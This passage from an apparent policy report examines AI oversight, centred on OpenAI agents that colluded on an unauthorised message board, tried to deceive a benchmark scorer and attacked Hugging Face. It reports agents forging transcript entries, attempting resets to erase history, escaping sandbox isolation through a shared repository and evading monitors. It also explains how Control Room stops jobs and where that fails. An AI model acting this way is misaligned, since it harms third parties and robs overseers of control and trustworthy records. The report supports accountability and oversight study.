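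An expert quoted in *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, an article from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, warns that "too many people perceive human oversight as a panacea". Reviewers can judge badly, partly because they often can't tell how a system reached its result. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that logs of inputs, outputs and tool calls aren't enough when people and AI share high-risk work, because many serious failures come from unclear roles, poor handovers and oversight that nobody properly exercised. Its argument about what an investigator needs is persuasive, but Article 12 doesn't expressly require records of how people and AI work together.

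The AI Act gives some protection to people who supervise high-risk systems. The deployer must give them training, authority and support, so it can't meet its duty just by putting a supervisor's name beside each decision. The retailer's refund agent is probably outside these rules, so its supervisors would depend for protection on employment law and on whatever the retailer chooses to record.

The worry is therefore mostly about which decisions a company logs. The retailer could record what the approval screen showed, how many requests were waiting, and who set the refund limit and the staffing level. It could also record whether supervisors who refused requests faced complaints about their speed. Some of this data would let managers watch staff more closely, so the retailer should restrict its use to investigations. A supervisor accused of a careless approval should also be able to see the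 data, since the company that holds it may be her accuser.

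## Experience in companies and AI laboratories

The measured results for systems such as GAAT, FORGE and Sapien come from benchmarks, prototypes and simulated tasks. They don't show how often these controls stop violations or interfere with legitimate work in a real company. The figures on shared keys that Otsuka and colleagues cite suggest that many companies still lack basic controls, but they cover only how agents log in, not how many companies can list all their agents, enforce a spending limit or stop a task halfway through.

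AI developers face a harder version of the problem because their research agents write and run programs, sometimes thousands at a time, and some tests require the agents to break into software. OpenAI and Anthropic have described their controls in some detail, and outside researchers have examined parts of both.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a benchmark that asks an agent to exploit a known software flaw and retrieve a hidden code as proof. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 of them communicated on an unauthorised message board. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, a nonprofit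 that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, another safety organisation.

The agents that began looking for ways to cheat usually had tasks that an error in the benchmark had made impossible. They soon worked out how to produce the hidden codes without exploiting anything. But they believed that the automatic scorer would also read their transcripts and reject a code obtained by cheating, although OpenAI had never switched on that check. They spent days looking for ways to deceive the scorer, and attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how it worked.

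The isolation failed at a shared service. Each agent had its own sandbox, but all could install software from the same internal repository, which wasn't designed to hide one user's activity from another. Agents found that they could leave messages there with only the permissions they needed to install software. Checking each agent's permissions separately would probably have revealed nothing wrong. This was a failure of complete mediation, because the barriers between agents didn't cover a service that could carry messages. The agents also reached the internet, partly through a compromised machine that a customer had rented from a cloud company, and found working Hugging Face credentials that somebody had left exposed online.

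OpenAI also could not rely on the agents to refuse. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% joined in. Their recorded reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task, but thought it would help the other agents.

The board was active from the evening of 8 July until at least 13 July, when the period under investigation ended. Activity fell sharply after many agents' runs ended together early on 12 July, and the investigators don't know why they ended. Hugging Face cut off the agents' access the next day. OpenAI has since said that agents had been using unauthorised message boards during training since May, and that the agents kept compromising its own systems after 13 July.

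### What the surviving records could establish

The investigators worked mainly from a copy of the message board, with over 70,000 messages and files, and about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' actions and reasoning. From these they could reconstruct who had joined the attack, the order of events and how the agents divided the work. The reasoning was especially useful for establishing motive. Without it, an investigator might have assumed that the agents attacked Hugging Face to steal answers.

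At least 20% of the agents showed a clear interest in tampering with the transcripts, and some developed a way to run one command while the transcript showed another. Wijk and colleagues found false entries of this kind in at least 96 transcripts, or about 7%. All the ones they noticed were small tests, such as a command that returned a different word from the one it should have printed. The true figure is probably higher, because the software that searched for false entries missed some, including those of the agent that founded the board.

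Earlier entries were more reliable. Agents could edit or delete log files inside their own containers, but several correctly inferred that OpenAI kept its real record elsewhere. The transcripts also still showed the steps they took to set up false entries. A few agents tried to trigger a reset that would have erased their recent history. The investigators saw no sign that any had succeeded by 13 July, although a successful reset would have removed some of the evidence that it had happened.

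Hugging Face could confirm part of the story independently, because OpenAI's agents and staff had no control over what it reported. It said it cut off access on 13 July, and the transcripts show the agents losing access at about that time.

But the investigation was narrow. OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions, which left out whether OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the agents had penetrated its systems and whether its planned fixes were adequate. The three researchers spent six days on site and had so much material that they delegated most of the reading to AI agents, using about $400,000 of free credits from OpenAI. In Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), Greenblatt describes these agents' analysis as often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

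OpenAI could also redact non-public information from the published account, and limited direct quotations of agents' reasoning to thirty. Wijk and colleagues report that, except where they say otherwise, OpenAI redacted nothing important to their conclusions. They also acknowledge that they didn't want to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this influenced some of their decisions about drafting and redaction. They stand by their findings, but the admission shows a weakness of voluntary access, because the company under investigation can decide whether to invite the same people back.

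California's lawsuit against OpenAI also refers to the Hugging Face break-in. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleges that it was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", and that OpenAI puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety. OpenAI can contest these allegations. If the case goes ahead, the state may be able to obtain records that the investigators never saw.

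### Containment after the incident

Immediately after the incident, OpenAI paused research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or use tools with access to the internet. It examined each type of work before allowing that work to restart. It says the new security standards have caused great cost and delay.

In a second failure, in September, a research model took advantage of a configuration error and contacted an outside chatbot, according to *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*, an article on the Russian news site The Insider. This time another AI model, used as a monitor, detected the problem. OpenAI paused training of its most powerful models until 1 October.

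OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes the safeguards the company had adopted by November. Its most advanced models now train without live internet access. Sandboxes limit what each model can do, virtual machines isolate its work from the underlying computer, and network barriers cut off the whole cluster. OpenAI also has teams of its strongest models continually try to reach the internet, escape their boundaries or contact agents they shouldn't be able to reach. These tests directly address the July failure because they could find a shared service the designers had overlooked. They can't rule out that such a service remains, and a model that finds a way out might not report it.

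A model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to staff use, and another before public release. OpenAI also says the July incident showed why it shouldn't rely on sandboxing alone. It now monitors its most advanced models in most settings, including all internal uses that involve tools. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists four automated monitoring layers. The first uses probes that read a model's internal activity, and later ones use AI reviewers and investigators. People then respond to what these layers find.

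### How Control Room stops a job

The monitors need a way to act on an alarm. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central service that can stop any research job from getting more output from a model. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, explains how it works:

1. When a researcher starts a job, the job's code gets a unique ID from Control Room.
2. Each time the job needs output from a model, it sends this ID to the inference engine, the software that runs the model. The engine checks with Control Room whether the job may continue.
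3. If a monitor or a researcher decides to stop the job, Control Room marks the ID as terminated.
4. The engine then refuses every further request that carries the ID.

Control Room is the decision point, and the inference engine is the enforcement point. OpenAI chose the engine because research code changes constantly and many teams write it, whereas requests to models pass through a few common routes. The order to stop therefore works even when a job is badly written.

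The engine stores and reuses recent answers from Control Room to cope with the volume of requests, so a terminated job may keep running for up to 35 seconds. OpenAI wants to reduce this delay to zero.

If Control Room fails, the engine rejects all requests until Control Room recovers. In November, this rule already applied to research on the most advanced models, and OpenAI planned to extend it to other research within days. OpenAI also checks for models running outside the system, where Control Room couldn't stop them.

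In the July incident, a 35-second delay would have made little difference. The agents sent an average of about nine messages a minute, so the delay would have allowed five or six more. The 35 seconds begin only after somebody decides to stop a job, and the time before that decision matters much more. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that OpenAI hasn't published independent test results, how many jobs it has stopped or how many of those stops were due to false alarms.

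Control Room also stops only the model's output, and CIOL points out that the job's other programs may continue. Some of the July agents set up programs to send information to the message board after the agents had finished. Cutting off a model wouldn't stop a program like that, so OpenAI would still depend on its sandboxes and network barriers.

Every research job that uses agents must have an approved safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that the work is acceptably safe. But OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September, called full safety cases an aspiration and said that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power would be difficult. An approved safety case in Control Room may therefore mean less than one in those industries.

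Outside researchers have found flaws in the monitoring that Control Room relies on. METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to examine OpenAI's internal system between 21 July and 11 August. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, they found a way agents could have kept hundreds of actions from being monitored, and a possible way for OpenAI's coding agents to bypass restrictions and act with their users' full permissions. The review covered the system as it stood on or before 21 July, and OpenAI was already expanding the system. OpenAI says it has fixed every flaw that affected its working safeguards, but the reviewers haven't verified the fixes.

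### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) assesses the danger from misalignment, meaning a model acting on aims that its developers didn't intend. Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, roughly the ability to misbehave without detection. It also relies on monitoring after the fact and on controls that can block an action, such as sandboxes and reviews of code changes. The worst case it considers is an unknown misalignment that affects a model's behaviour generally. Anthropic rates its safeguards as only "somewhat likely" to mitigate catastrophic harm in this case.

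In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's assessment in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They thought the report fell far short of confidently ruling out misalignment, and they weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher level of risk.

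The low risk may therefore not last, because a monitor that is good enough for agents with limited abilities may fail when the next model is better at avoiding it. Anthropic's report also has a section on a case of unrestricted agents with access to sensitive resources running without monitoring, according to the headings in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*.

After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version of its report, Jurkovic and colleagues thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. However, they worked only from Anthropic's internal report and didn't inspect the monitoring system. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their review, but they say it made no redactions and that its feedback didn't change their conclusions.

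METR's second review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), was published in November and covers the risk that AI could speed up AI research. This time Anthropic provided extensive non-public data as well as the private report. METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but thinks those models may already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Anthropic could redact non-public information, and METR could disclose that it had done so. METR did this in a passage quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, which states that Anthropic redacted some of the findings that most influenced METR's conclusions about risk. Readers can't check those findings, but they know that important evidence is missing.

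### What outside evaluators may see and publish

Anthropic and OpenAI now let evaluators work inside their offices. Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR in October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), and OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in November. The table compares METR's terms at Anthropic with Apollo's at OpenAI. It draws on CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* and the terms quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

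| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months |
| Systems | Internal tools broadly comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors | Selected models, training data, monitoring systems and flagged behaviour |
| Conversations with staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information as they would with colleagues | Apollo can speak to staff whom OpenAI has approved, and must involve OpenAI before a substantive conversation with anyone else |
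| Publication | No prior approval | Two reports, without information from staff conversations unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently |
| Redactions | Limited categories, such as customer data, legally privileged information and some details of model architecture | Confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable |
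| What evaluators can say about redactions | What kind of information is missing, and whether they think the redaction was justified | How the redactions affect their conclusions |

Terms also vary within each company. Anthropic has three tiers of evaluator, and only METR is in the highest tier. Those in the lowest, such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, need Anthropic's permission to publish. At OpenAI, METR will examine alignment and monitoring, focusing on the company's largest reinforcement learning run. The scope is narrower than METR had proposed. Transluce has access only to models, documents and staff that OpenAI has approved. Goodfire will publish its findings, although its main audience is OpenAI's researchers.

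These arrangements improve on the pilot review of OpenAI's monitoring. After that review, OpenAI received a 61-page report while the public got a broad summary, and the reviewers couldn't independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted. Google and Meta have also allowed some outside scrutiny, joining Anthropic and OpenAI in a pilot assessment of their internal agents that METR describes in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

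Critics argue that OpenAI hasn't provided the "employee-like access" that its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, points out in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. She also thinks conversations with staff help evaluators discover what they have missed. Mother Jones, whose parent company is suing OpenAI, makes similar criticisms of OpenAI's control over staff and information. OpenAI replies that no standards yet exist for this kind of evaluation, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time.

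OpenAI has a reasonable case for requiring confirmation of what staff say, since employees may be wrong. But employees may also know about failures that were never logged, and the rule gives OpenAI some control over whether the public hears about them. Apollo can at least report that OpenAI refused to confirm something. METR's terms at Anthropic are stronger on this point, although METR will still rely heavily on records from Anthropic's own systems.

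Evaluators may also have too little time to use their access well. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argues that six people can't audit a leading AI developer, and that keeping up with its internal documents would take most of their time. The Hugging Face investigation supports his concern, because it covered a single incident and its three researchers still had to leave most of the reading to unreliable AI agents.

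Some claims are much easier to check. An evaluator with permission to run a harmless job at OpenAI could order Control Room to stop it and time how long the model continued to respond. Repeating this unannounced on different types of job would test the 35-second limit without relying on OpenAI's logs.
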